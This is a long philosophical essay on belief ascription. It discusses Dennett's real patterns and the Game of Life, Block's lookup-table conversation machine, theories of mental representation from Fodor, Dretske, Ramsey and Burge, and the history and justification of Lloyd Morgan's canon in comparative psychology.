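Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off and has eight neighbours. Time advances in ticks. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on, whatever it was before. Otherwise it will be off. This one rule is the whole physics of the Life world. Nothing in that world is hidden or random, so anybody with enough patience can predict it perfectly.

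Even so, people who play with it soon start talking about objects made of many cells. A group of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and another group, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Under the rule, nothing moves, because cells only switch on and off in place. But someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict roughly what will happen without working out every cell, as long as no stray debris interferes.

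Mathematicians have proved that such parts could be combined into a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a machine of this kind that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. Even if each cell were only a millimetre wide, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres across. From far enough away to see the whole machine, it would look like a hazy glow.

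Someone who wants to know the machine's next move could apply Conway's rule to trillions of cells for a few hundred thousand ticks. They could instead treat the pattern of cells as a computer and follow its program. Once they know which groups of cells stand for which moves, the method that takes the least calculation is to treat the machine as a chess player and work out White's best move, which a person can sometimes do in their head. This is riskier, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine. Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are more reliable than predictions from beliefs when the two conflict, but says they usually require an impractical amount of calculation.

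In this example, we can't excuse ascribing beliefs to the machine by saying that we don't understand its physics. We still have the excuse, which McCarthy had also noted, that we calculate too slowly. An observer with an unlimited computer would predict every move from Conway's rule and make fewer mistakes than an observer who thinks about chess. For the first observer, the advantage of the chess description is that it is shorter, and the question is whether that is enough to justify ascribing beliefs to the machine.

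### Does the pattern survive an observer who doesn't need it?

Dennett has a good answer to Nozick if having beliefs requires only that a shorter description exist, whether or not anybody needs it. However good the Martians are at physics, the description of the stockbroker as someone who wants shares is still shorter than the physical one. By this standard, we would still have beliefs after the Martians arrived.

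Dennett's reply to the philosopher John Haugeland weakens the claim that a complete physics would miss the pattern. Haugeland saw a tension between defining patterns as things observers can recognise and calling them objective. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) answers that some observer must be able to recognise the pattern in principle, and that this observer could be as large as the whole universe. But then the Martians, who have all the data, could in principle find the pattern too, even though their physics leaves it out.

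The lectern is harder to exclude than it first seemed. Suppose someone records its position every hour for a year. "It wants to stay where it is and knows how to" is far shorter than the list of nearly nine thousand identical entries, so it seems to describe a real pattern under the definition in *Real Patterns*. But "it stays where it is" is even shorter and predicts just as much, which disqualifies the intentional description. To exclude the lectern, Dennett has to compare the intentional description with the best mechanistic one as well as with the bit map. He made that comparison in *True Believers*, but the definition he gave ten years later omits it.

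With the comparison restored, Dennett's view becomes a version of the indispensability test that doesn't mention what any observer needs. It is also stricter than he wanted, because the rule about 66 and 70 degrees would exclude the simple thermostat as well. Bennett urged him to accept that result and to drop the word "stance", which made him sound like "more of a libertine about intentionality" than he was.

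Dennett preferred to treat the thermostat as the bottom of a scale. He imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It might also choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to a water tank or a train and have it still work, so its states become more definitely about heat and about the room it is in. Dennett saw no particular moment at which it would begin to represent the world. His examples explain well how a device's beliefs could become more definite, but they don't show that the first thermostat had any.

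### Two patterns in one person

Because patterns can be noisy, the same data may contain more than one. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a row. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and so makes fewer errors but has to work much harder on each prediction. Both can get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of their patterns is real.

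He then has them interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they sometimes make different predictions. Brown may expect her to kill herself when Jones does not. Each is right some of the times they disagree, and the record may contain nothing that would help either do better. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. Even if she does kill herself, Jones can count it as one of the errors he had allowed for, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting that she would order the steak. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ, because switching between the scales never changes a prediction.

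So Dennett's claim that belief is objective has a limit. There are objective facts about how well each interpretation predicts Ella and whether they are tied, but there may be no fact about which of the disputed beliefs she has. This is easy to accept on the evidential reading of the test, since evidence often supports two hypotheses equally. The constitutive reading implies that Ella's beliefs are themselves partly unsettled, which Dennett accepted. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support the realism about the mind that Dennett wanted.

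### What it adds to call a pattern real

Philosophers of science have since applied Dennett's idea to much more than belief. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses it to explain how there can be a fluid in a box when the most detailed theory of the box describes only atoms. Describing about 10²⁴ atoms takes six numbers per atom, three for position and three for velocity. The theory of fluids needs only a few smoothly varying quantities, such as density and temperature, and physicists can derive much of it from the theory of atoms. Wallace says the fluid is a pattern in what the atoms do, and that it is real because theories that include it explain and predict so much.

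Wallace thinks that this is roughly right, but that it doesn't explain what the word "real" adds. The word can't mean that the pattern exists, because sorting patterns into real ones and mere ones already assumes that they all exist. It also can't mean that calling the pattern real is useful, because a scientist who used the pattern without the label would do exactly the same science. If calling a pattern real only means that it is convenient to talk about, then fluids and beliefs are useful fictions, which is the view Dennett was trying to avoid.

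Wallace's solution is to stop treating lists of what exists as fundamental. A physical theory represents the world mathematically, and we then say in English which things exist by looking for the most helpful description of what the mathematics represents. At the scale where the theory of fluids works, that description includes fluids. Wallace then asks, more tentatively, whether people have beliefs, and answers with "a clear YES", because the theory that ascribes beliefs to people is fairly reliable and the best description of what it represents includes beliefs. Beliefs exist at certain scales and in certain circumstances, but so do atoms and probably even space and time.

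This answers the complaint that beliefs are only patterns, but it doesn't show that the theory of belief is as well founded as the theory of fluids. Wallace says that physicists accept new higher-level things only as part of a theory derived or constructed from the level below, and that for thought we have "at most, suggestive fragments" of such a derivation. He expects lower-level mechanisms to explain why the intentional stance works, and why brain damage or LSD can stop it working. But he says that whether beliefs match particular parts of those mechanisms is a further scientific question, and that people have beliefs either way.

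### Whether any pattern fails to be real

McAllister (2026) makes a more radical criticism in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, arguing that nobody has found a way to separate real patterns from the rest. Any series of measurements E can be written as A + R, where A is any pattern of the same length and R is what remains after subtracting A from E. The data therefore contain every possible pattern A, each with some amount of noise.

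Scientists often find several patterns in the same data and regard them all as real. In measurements of sea height, for example, the earth's rotation produces a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator. The uneven distribution of the earth's mass produces broad hills and valleys, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller patterns.

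McAllister considers two ways of excluding bogus patterns. One is to require that a pattern continue in new data. But every pattern appears in new data with some amount of noise, so a pattern fails to continue only in the sense that its noise exceeds some threshold, and McAllister thinks any threshold is arbitrary. The other is to require that the pattern shorten the description of the data. But how much it shortens the description depends on what else affects the data, so a pattern with a genuine cause may shorten it less than one with no cause.

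McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, because something in the world causes each part of the data, including the parts we call noise. For example, astronomers ignored the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their records of starlight until R. Elizabeth Griffin used them to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. McAllister presents his conclusion as completing Dennett's idea rather than refuting it.

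For a theory of belief, it is closer to a refutation. If every pattern is real, so is the pattern in the lectern's supposed desire to stay put, and the reality of the pattern can't explain why the stockbroker has beliefs and the lectern has none. But the argument about new data seems too quick, because one level of noise isn't arbitrary for Dennett's gamblers. When half the dots are wrong, they would do no better by betting on the bars than by guessing.

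That level still won't exclude the lectern, since anyone who bets that it will stay put will win every time. Comparison with "it stays where it is" does exclude it. The comparison requires only that one description be simpler than another and predict as much, or be equally simple and predict more, so it works even if every pattern is real. McAllister allows scientists to choose patterns on such grounds, but regards the choice as practical and denies that it shows what the world contains. This is only a small problem for the evidential reading, because a practical reason for preferring an explanation can still be a good one. But anyone who holds the constitutive reading has to explain why having beliefs should depend on which description is better, and Dennett's definition of a real pattern doesn't explain this.

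## The view that belief depends on inner structure, however useful the description

Many philosophers think that whether a system has beliefs depends on how it produces its behaviour, not on which description of it is better. On this view, an account in terms of beliefs could be shorter and more accurate than any rival and still be false. The best-known argument for the view describes an imaginary machine that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour but has no thoughts.

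### A machine that looks up its answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends too much on the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and returning a stock question, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and considers a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. (By "intelligent" he means roughly that something can think or reason, not that it is clever.)

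He then describes a machine that meets the standard. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose a large team lists all the ones in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records the list on tape. When someone types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in the replies belongs to the programmers.

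The argument also applies to physical behavior. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many such series could arrive in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a movement for each. The resulting robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation, but only by looking up stored movements.

Block thought one could refute the old behaviourist theories of belief and desire without this machine. Those theories equated each belief or desire with a tendency to behave in certain ways, and overlooked the fact that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only in combination. Dennett and Bennett already allow for this.

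The machine is a more serious problem for them. An observer who treats it as Aunt Bertha will predict its replies well, and probably no other short description would do as well. In Dennett's terms, the tape is a gigantic bit map and Aunt Bertha's beliefs are a pattern in it, but nothing in the machine uses the pattern. The machine probably meets Bennett's unity condition too. The many remarks that call for the same reply need not resemble one another as stimuli, and because the programmers had a purpose, their grouping is no coincidence. The machine resembles one of Bennett's frozen animals, with a reaction in stock for every occasion, but it is harder to reply "Why not?" to the suggestion that the machine has beliefs.

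### Is the machine a fair example?

No such tape could exist in a universe like ours. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the standard was meant to define intelligence, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

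This seems right about definitions, and it counts against the constitutive reading of the indispensability test, but it does little to weaken the evidential reading. Nobody can make the tape, so anything that converses sensibly on every subject must be doing more than looking up whole conversations, and its replies are still good evidence of that. Someone could try to defend the definition by adding that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially. But that is a condition on what happens inside the system, so, as Block points out, anyone who adds it accepts his main claim.

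Block also rejects the objection that all machines owe their intelligence to their programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, much as ours is our own although our parents produced us. But when the table machine makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who would seem a genius to anyone watching only one board.

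Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If that is right, a test based on behaviour could still work, though it would have to consider more than whether the replies are sensible.

Block concludes only that one particular kind of inner process isn't enough for intelligence, whatever behaviour it produces. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but says he wishes he could better explain what that is.

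### Crumpled shirts and bright light

Other philosophers have tried to say what must be inside a system for it to represent anything, which belief requires. A frog is a simple test case. It snaps at small dark things that move past it, including pellets, but ignores dead flies that lie still. Some cells in its visual system fire when something small and dark moves across its view, and they help trigger the snap. Block's argument doesn't settle whether the frog represents flies, because the frog isn't echoing a programmer but may still lack the richness that Block's machine lacks.

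Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations, and critics asked where he would stop ascribing them. According to Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, Fodor accepted that without a principled boundary he would have no good reason to deny them even to paper clips. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he proposed a boundary based on what he called nonnomic properties. A property is nonnomic if nothing falls under a scientific law because it has that property. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, repeats Fodor's examples of being a left shoe and being a crumpled shirt. Scientific laws apply to a crumpled shirt because of properties such as its weight or chemistry, not because it is a crumpled shirt.

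A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, swims away from bright light. Brightness figures in laws, so a law can connect the light directly with the swimming, and Fodor, like Bermúdez, saw no need for a representation in between. But people iron shirts because the shirts are crumpled, and being crumpled does not figure in laws; two crumpled shirts may have very little in common physically. On Fodor's account, the shirt reflects light in ways that fall under laws, and the light puts a person into certain sensory states. The person infers from the information in these states that the shirt is crumpled. A law can then connect seeing something as a crumpled shirt, given the person's other mental states, with getting out the iron. Fodor called responding to such properties "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve".

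The frog seems to belong in the same category as the paramecium, because size, darkness and movement all figure in laws and together appear to explain when the frog snaps.

Campbell asks how anyone could know that the paramecium is avoiding bright light and not the sun. Being the sun is a nonnomic property, and if the creature also swims away from a lamp, we could say that it mistook the lamp for the sun. Fodor admitted that he had no strict criterion, but he listed some signs that a creature has representations. A person may say what they are responding to. The response may stay the same while the physical properties vary, as when someone recognises shirts however they are crumpled. Or creatures with different information may respond differently to the same stimulus. Campbell objects that we can't check whether these signs are reliable without already knowing which creatures have representations.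 This objection is too strong against the second sign, which anyone can look for by changing the stimulus, as Bennett did with the leopards. But using that sign means that Fodor would in practice recognise a believer by much the same evidence as Bennett.

Campbell's other objection is stronger. If Fred sees a film stunt and takes it for a car crash, he calls an ambulance just as he would for a real crash. His belief that there has been a crash explains the call equally well whether or not there was one. So it isn't clear that nonnomic properties of the things around us explain any behaviour, and Fodor's criterion requires that they do.

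### Why a state controls movement

Fred Dretske looked to an animal's past to explain what its beliefs contribute to its behavior. His theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), as Ludwig sets it out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), starts with indication. A state indicates that a light is on if, under certain fixed background conditions, the state occurs only when the light is on. By this definition an indicator can't be wrong, but a belief can, so indication alone isn't enough for belief. Dretske described beliefs as "those internal structures that have acquired control over output", and held that they acquired this control because of what they indicate.

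Stich illustrates this with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar brings food if a light is on. At first, some state of the rat's visual system indicates that the light is on but does not cause the rat to press the bar. After training, the state does cause the rat to press, because the state indicated that the light was on. Indicating that the light is on has become the state's function, which it can fail to perform, as a watch can fail to tell the time. Stich concludes that, for Dretske, the rat has a belief or at least a "proto-belief".

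Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A drop in temperature below 68 degrees triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater. It turns on the heater and not the washing machine because somebody wired it that way, which Dretske called the structuring cause. Nerve signals explain why the rat's paw moves now, and he thought that beliefs explain why its brain has come to respond to the light by moving the paw. If he was right, neither explanation makes the other unnecessary.

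Dretske counted a state as a belief only if it gained control of behavior through the animal's own learning. The frog's snap is inherited, so it doesn't involve belief. If a frog learned to leave bees alone after a sting, the state responsible for that might qualify. None of the reactions of Bennett's frozen animals would involve belief by this standard.

Ludwig raises several problems for Dretske's account. If someone who came into existence fully grown five minutes ago opened a window, we would happily explain this by saying that they wanted some air, even though they have learned nothing. Beliefs are also too flexible. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I think and want, so there is no one movement that the belief could have acquired the function of causing. This suggests that the trained rat is at best a very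 simple case, and that Papineau was right to look for states that combine with different motivations.

Ludwig's most damaging objection is that, on Dretske's theory, a state's content comes too late to explain how the state gained control of behavior. The state represents the light only once it has come to control the pressing, and it gained that control because it indicated the light during training. Dretske might still be right about which states have content, but his theory was meant to show how content explains what animals do.

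### States that only pass a signal on

William Ramsey (not Frank Ramsey) thinks that scientists are far too quick to conclude that they have found representations. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he compares representations to the celestial spheres of early astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the earth every day, and a solid sphere explained how they kept their positions. Copernicus proposed that the earth spins instead, so the stars could stand still and the sphere was no longer needed to explain their motion, but he and others kept it anyway. Ramsey thinks that representations do help explain thinking in theories that describe it as computation with symbols. In most newer theories, including those based on neural networks, he thinks the word has come to mean little more than an inner state that causes something.

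He therefore sets the "job description challenge". Anyone who says that a state is a representation must explain, in physical or computational terms, "how it actually serves as a representation in a physical system" (Ramsey's book, quoted in Ward (2026), *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*). The state must have content, and the content must matter to how the system uses the state. Ramsey thinks that receptors, states that occur reliably in response to something in the environment, don't meet this demand, and he calls them relay switches. The immune system, for example, responds reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say that its role is to represent them.

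The frog's cells are a standard example. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, lists them and the Venus flytrap's prey detector as cases where only the receptor idea justifies talk of representation. On Ramsey's view, the cells pass a signal on towards the tongue, and saying that they represent flies adds nothing to that description. An animal that used an inner map to try out a route before taking it would have a much better claim to having representations, because parts of the map would stand in for places while the animal worked out where to go.

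According to Sprevak, Ramsey concludes that most of cognitive science could replace representations with relays or dispositions and carry on much as before. Ward notes that several philosophers, including Sprevak, think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. *Representation Re-construed* proposes counting receptors as representations only in systems that we construe as organisms. The frog's cells would then count as representations, but representation would depend partly on how somebody construes the system, which Ramsey's challenge was meant to avoid.

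Ward applies the challenge to states that direct behaviour, as desires do. A nerve cell in the spinal cord can trigger a muscle contraction without representing a command to contract. Ward argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours, because mentioning the outcome only then helps explain how the system succeeds under changing conditions. Ward thus requires a single inner state to have the flexibility that Bennett looked for in an animal's behaviour as a whole. Whatever makes the frog snap probably doesn't have it.

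### The same size at different distances

Tyler Burge's argument about magnetic bacteria is part of a longer attempt, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), to find the lowest level at which anything represents the world. Burge places that level at perception, and his main evidence for perception is perceptual constancy, the capacity to perceive a feature of the world as the same while its effect on the senses changes.

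For example, when a friend walks from five metres away to ten, the image of her on your retina shrinks to about half its height, but she doesn't seem to shrink. The image alone can't determine how tall she is, because somebody half her height would produce the same image from half the distance. Your visual system has to combine the image with cues about distance, and it can get her height wrong. Burge thinks scientists can't explain this process without mentioning what the resulting state represents, which is the size of something in the world. He thinks they can explain the behaviour of the bacterium *E. coli* without mentioning representation. The bacterium also compensates for changes, but only in the concentration of chemicals at its own surface.

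Experiments by David Ingle and others suggest that, over short distances, frogs choose their prey partly by its real size and not just by the size of its retinal image. If so, the frog has a perceptual constancy, which meets Burge's condition for perception. But Burge thinks that beliefs have a sentence-like structure that perception lacks, so a frog might see a small thing nearby without believing anything about it.

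Constancies may not require representation. A camera could multiply an image's size by its autofocus distance reading and get the same result for an object at any distance. Burge needs a reason beyond the calculation itself to treat the frog's calculation as perception but not the camera's.

### Whose explanatory need?

Fodor, Dretske, Ramsey and Burge all rely on explanatory need, as defenders of the indispensability test do. Fodor introduced representations to solve a puzzle about behaviour, and Burge rejected them in bacteria because biologists can explain what bacteria do without them. But these philosophers ask whether a system's states do something because of their content, regardless of who is observing it. Our beliefs would be just as real if Nozick's Martians could predict us without mentioning them. Conversely, the table machine would still have no beliefs even if observers could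 not predict it without attributing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it.

On this view, the usefulness of a description is only evidence of belief. If attributing beliefs to an animal predicts its behaviour well, we have reason to suspect that it has the right kind of inner structure, but an anatomist could later find that it doesn't. This view fits the reaction of Bennett's naturalist to the chameleon better than Dennett's view does.

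But anatomy probably won't settle the matter. Given the evidence about size, the frog has representations by Burge's criterion but not by Fodor's or Ramsey's, and a complete diagram of its brain wouldn't show which criterion to use. In the objections to both Fodor and Dretske, the inner state clearly has an effect, but its content may not. A thermostat's metal strip closes the switch because of its shape, and would do so even if its curling meant nothing.

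### Minds built unlike ours

A requirement about inner structure may also exclude creatures we would otherwise accept without hesitation. The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote that if a robot or a Martian could use language as we do, we could credit it with knowledge of meaning "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its insides were entirely different. Block agrees about the Martians. He imagines that we have traded with them and enjoyed their films for years when psychologists discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that they had never been intelligent. Block says his argument doesn't lead to that conclusion, because it rules out only one kind of processing and doesn't require any particular kind.

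That defence works for Block, but not for anyone who thinks belief requires a particular inner structure. If the Martians came into existence fully formed, Dretske would have to say that they have no beliefs until they learn something. If they recognised crumpled shirts without making inferences, Fodor would have to deny either that they represent shirts or that shirts are hard to detect. Even Block's judgement may depend on how human beings work. He says that if people turned out to work like his machine, he might have to call the machine intelligent.

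Philosophers who identify belief with dispositions avoid this problem. *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry 2023) describes their dispute with those who identify belief with inner states. For Eric Schwitzgebel, to believe that three cats are meowing in the kitchen is to tend to act, think and feel as if they are. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, the belief is a part of the mind or brain that produces those tendencies. Schwitzgebel argues that when we talk about belief, we ought to care most about the overall pattern of tendencies. On his view, any creature with the pattern can have the belief, whatever it is made of.

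Block's lookup robot would have all of a person's tendencies to act. A dispositionalist doesn't have to call it a believer, though, because Schwitzgebel also counts tendencies to think and feel. When the robot opens an empty cupboard, it may say "Oh!" without feeling any surprise. But this reply also depends on what goes on inside the robot, even if it doesn't specify any parts, and it would be harder to detect surprise in a frog than to detect a circuit.

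Curry thinks both sides are right about different things. At 7:28 one evening, Curry's cats were meowing because they believed it was dinner time, although dinner wasn't until nine. In the everyday sense of "believe", this describes the overall pattern of the cats' behavior. In some cognitive scientists' sense, it is a hypothesis about the working parts of their minds, and it could be false even if the everyday description is true. Separating the two senses would help researchers say what they are looking for in an animal. But it may make the everyday sense broader than it is, since many people who had chatted happily with Aunt Bertha would probably stop thinking she had opinions once they had seen the tape.

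## The case for Morgan's canon

Nobody in the 1890s could look inside a dog to see how it had solved a problem, the way one can open Block's machine and find the tape. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, first published in 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for interpreting animals under these conditions: "in no case may we interpret an action as the outcome of" a higher mental faculty if we can interpret it as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". He explained "higher" and "lower" with the example of his own dog.

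### The dog and the gate

Tony, a fox terrier, could let himself out into the road by lifting the latch of the iron garden gate with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. A passer-by might have concluded that he understood latches. Futility Closet's *Using One's Head* (2015) quotes another version of the story, in which Morgan imagined the thoughts such an observer might credit to the dog. Tony first asks himself why the gate stays shut and answers that the latch holds it.

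But Morgan had watched Tony learn the trick. At first, when Morgan let him out of the front door, Tony ran up and down the low wall beside the gate, putting his head out between the railings in different places to look at the road. After three or four minutes he happened to put his head out under the latch, which lifted. He pulled back and was already looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open, and he ran out. From then on, Morgan waited for Tony to open the gate himself. Tony gradually tried fewer wrong places, but he needed about a dozen outings over nearly three weeks before he went straight to the latch. In *The Animal Mind*, Morgan adds that he used many biscuits trying to teach Tony to lift the latch with his muzzle instead of the back of his head, and failed. A dog that understood that raising the latch frees the gate would probably have learned faster, and it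 shouldn't have mattered to him which part of his head he used.

*Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012) recounts that Morgan divided mental activity into instinct, intelligence and reason, in ascending order. By "intelligence" he meant only the ability to learn from experience by association. Reason requires an animal to grasp the general relation between a means and an end, and to act on it. Tony had learned to associate looking out at one particular spot with getting into the road. Intelligence was enough to explain how he opened the gate, so Morgan's rule prohibited calling the behaviour rational.

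One of Morgan's students described a staghound whose success can be explained even more simply. It also opened a latched door, but by scratching all over the door until a paw happened to hit the handle. After three years it was no quicker than at the start.

### Romanes and his correspondents

Many of the stories about clever animals circulating at the time came from George Romanes, a protégé of Charles Darwin. Romanes wanted to show that human and animal minds differ only in degree, and in *Animal Intelligence* (1882) he collected evidence about animals from amoebas to elephants. Most of it was anecdotes from letters, scientific publications and his own observations.

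In *Building a science of animal minds*, Fitzpatrick and Goodrich describe Morgan's objection to these reports. In one, an orangutan couldn't reach a key because its rope was too short, so it untied three knots in the rope. The witness also reported that the animal had recognised "the nature of the obstacle to his desires". Morgan pointed out in 1886 that the witness had seen the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that someone else might have inferred something different.

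Romanes's categories made such inferences easy, because he counted anything an individual animal learned from experience as a product of reason. If a dog learned to allow for the current when swimming across a river, Romanes concluded that it understood how currents affect swimmers. Morgan replied that the dog might merely have associated one starting point with ending up in the mud and another, further upstream, with a good landing place. Morgan meant his category of intelligence to cover animals like this one, which learn what works without understanding why.

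In 1886 Morgan doubted that a science of animal minds was possible. He compared it to doing astronomy with mirrors of unknown curvature, because psychologists could only interpret animals by analogy with their own minds. In 1884, replying to Morgan's earlier writings, Romanes had objected that such doubts would also rule out a science of human minds. By 1890 Morgan was more optimistic and had adopted a forerunner of the canon, which was to assume that an animal isn't reasoning unless well-observed facts require it.

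Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, thinks textbooks are unfair to both Morgan and Romanes when they present the canon as an attack on Romanes, as they often do. Romanes had rules for handling anecdotes, and he often printed a report in full without accepting everything in it. For example, a Mrs Hutton told him she had seen ants bury their dead and kill other ants that wouldn't help with the digging. Romanes cited her only as a witness to the burying, which he thought might be an instinct evolved for hygiene. After Romanes died, Morgan praised his "patient collection of data" and mourned him as a friend.

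Historians still disagree about what Morgan wanted the canon to do. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, Alan Costall sees it as a way to make Romanes's own approach more rigorous, while Gregory Radick traces it to Morgan's belief that animals can't reason because they have no language. If Radick is right, Morgan partly assumed what he later claimed to find. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich themselves connect the canon with Morgan's turn to experiments, and especially with his interest in how behaviour develops. The story of the latch supports their view, because someone who saw only the finished trick couldn't have told how Tony learned it.

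Morgan's later editions describe similar experiments by others. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in small cages that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and found that the cats clawed about until they made the right movement by chance. He released other cats whenever they licked or scratched themselves. They learned to do this too, although licking has no intelligible connection with a door, and over time the lick was reduced to a trace of the full movement.

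Alexander Hill taught a terrier called Peter to open a box by lifting a stiff latch with his nose, and Peter did it whenever he found the box shut. Hill then sent him to bed without supper and put a hot grilled bone in the box the next morning. Peter smelled the bone, sniffed at the box and pushed it, but he went away twice without lifting the latch. Hours later he went straight to the box and opened it. Much the same happened when Hill repeated the experiment two weeks later. Peter knew how to open the box and that it contained meat, but at first he didn't connect the two facts. Hill thought that the smell had distracted him from the latch. A person can also overlook something obvious when excited, so the experiment doesn't prove that Peter couldn't reason. But his failure is easier to explain if lifting the latch was a habit that the sight of it usually triggered.

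### Why the canon was not a rule of simplicity

Psychologists later came to treat the canon as a version of the principle that simpler explanations are better. Thomas puts some of the blame on Edwin Boring's influential 1929 history of psychology. Morgan had explicitly rejected this idea. He conceded that it often seems simpler to explain what animals do by reason than by a long series of associations, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". It would be simpler to say that a creator made all living things by command than that they evolved, and simpler to say that an earthquake opened the Grand Canyon than that a river wore it away over long ages.

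Likewise, "Tony understands the latch" is much shorter than the story of the railings, the accident and the dozen outings. Morgan added that an explanation like this is simple only because it assumes a complicated mind. *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (Karin-D'Arcy, 2005) cites the psychologist Donald Dewsbury's similar distinction between simple explanations and simple psychological processes. The canon favours simple processes, even if describing how they produced the behaviour takes much longer. Dennett, by contrast, counts patterns as real because they shorten the description.

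### Morgan's argument from evolution

Morgan based the canon on evolution. He began with the problem that each of us knows only one mind directly. He imagined a thinking chronometer trying to work out what was inside other timepieces. It would expect a mainspring in every one, because it would know nothing about the weights and pendulum of a kitchen clock.

He then compared three ways of measuring a dog's mind against a human one. On the method of levels, the dog has our lower faculties but lacks the highest. On the method of uniform reduction, it has all our faculties, each weaker by the same proportion. On the method of variation, any faculty may be stronger or weaker than ours, or missing. Morgan thought natural selection made variation the most likely, since different faculties would help animals with different ways of life. An animal might therefore not have evolved reason, so he concluded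 that we shouldn't assume it has without good grounds.

Philosophers have generally considered this argument fatally flawed. According to Heyes, Elliott Sober once objected that if faculties can vary freely, an animal could have a higher faculty without a lower one just as well as the reverse, which gives us no reason to prefer the lower. But Sober now thinks that Morgan had a good argument after all. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find it in two of his other assumptions, although their main aim is to show how the argument fits into his thinking and not to defend it. Applied to Tony, the argument has three premises:

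1. Any animal that can reason can also learn by association.
2. A new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.
3. Learning by association is enough for a dog to open the gate as Tony does.

Suppose that dogs did evolve the ability to reason. Given the first premise, they could also learn by association, so they could get the benefits of tricks like Tony's without reasoning. Reason must therefore have evolved because of some other advantage, and Tony's trick gives us no grounds for thinking that dogs evolved it. But we must grant that Tony can learn by association whether or not he can reason. If we explain the trick by reason, we credit him with an extra faculty for which the trick gives us no evidence.

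Suppose someone initially thinks there is a one in ten chance that dogs can both associate and reason. If dogs would learn to open gates in this way equally often whether or not they could reason, seeing one do it should leave that estimate unchanged. The claim that every reasoning animal can also associate doesn't determine what that first estimate should be. It implies that at least as many animals associate as reason, but animals that only associate could still be more or less common than animals that do both. The claim about new advantages makes a low initial estimate sensible for an animal that has never been seen to do anything that needs reason.

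Each premise can fail. Morgan thought that reason analyses what experience has already supplied, which makes it plausible that a reasoning animal also learns by association. But other higher faculties may not depend on lower ones in this way, and a species can lose a faculty its ancestors needed, as snakes lost their legs. A faculty might also evolve as a by-product of something else, such as a larger brain, without bringing any advantage of its own.

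A higher faculty may produce the same behaviour as association, but sooner. A dog that understood latches might have needed one outing instead of a dozen, which could be an advantage. Anyone who saw only the finished trick would miss this, which is another reason to watch how an animal learns before deciding that association is enough to explain what it does.

Finally, dogs might have evolved reason for some other purpose, such as dealing with other dogs, and then used it to open gates. Morgan allowed for this in the 1903 edition, where he added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher explanation if we already have independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

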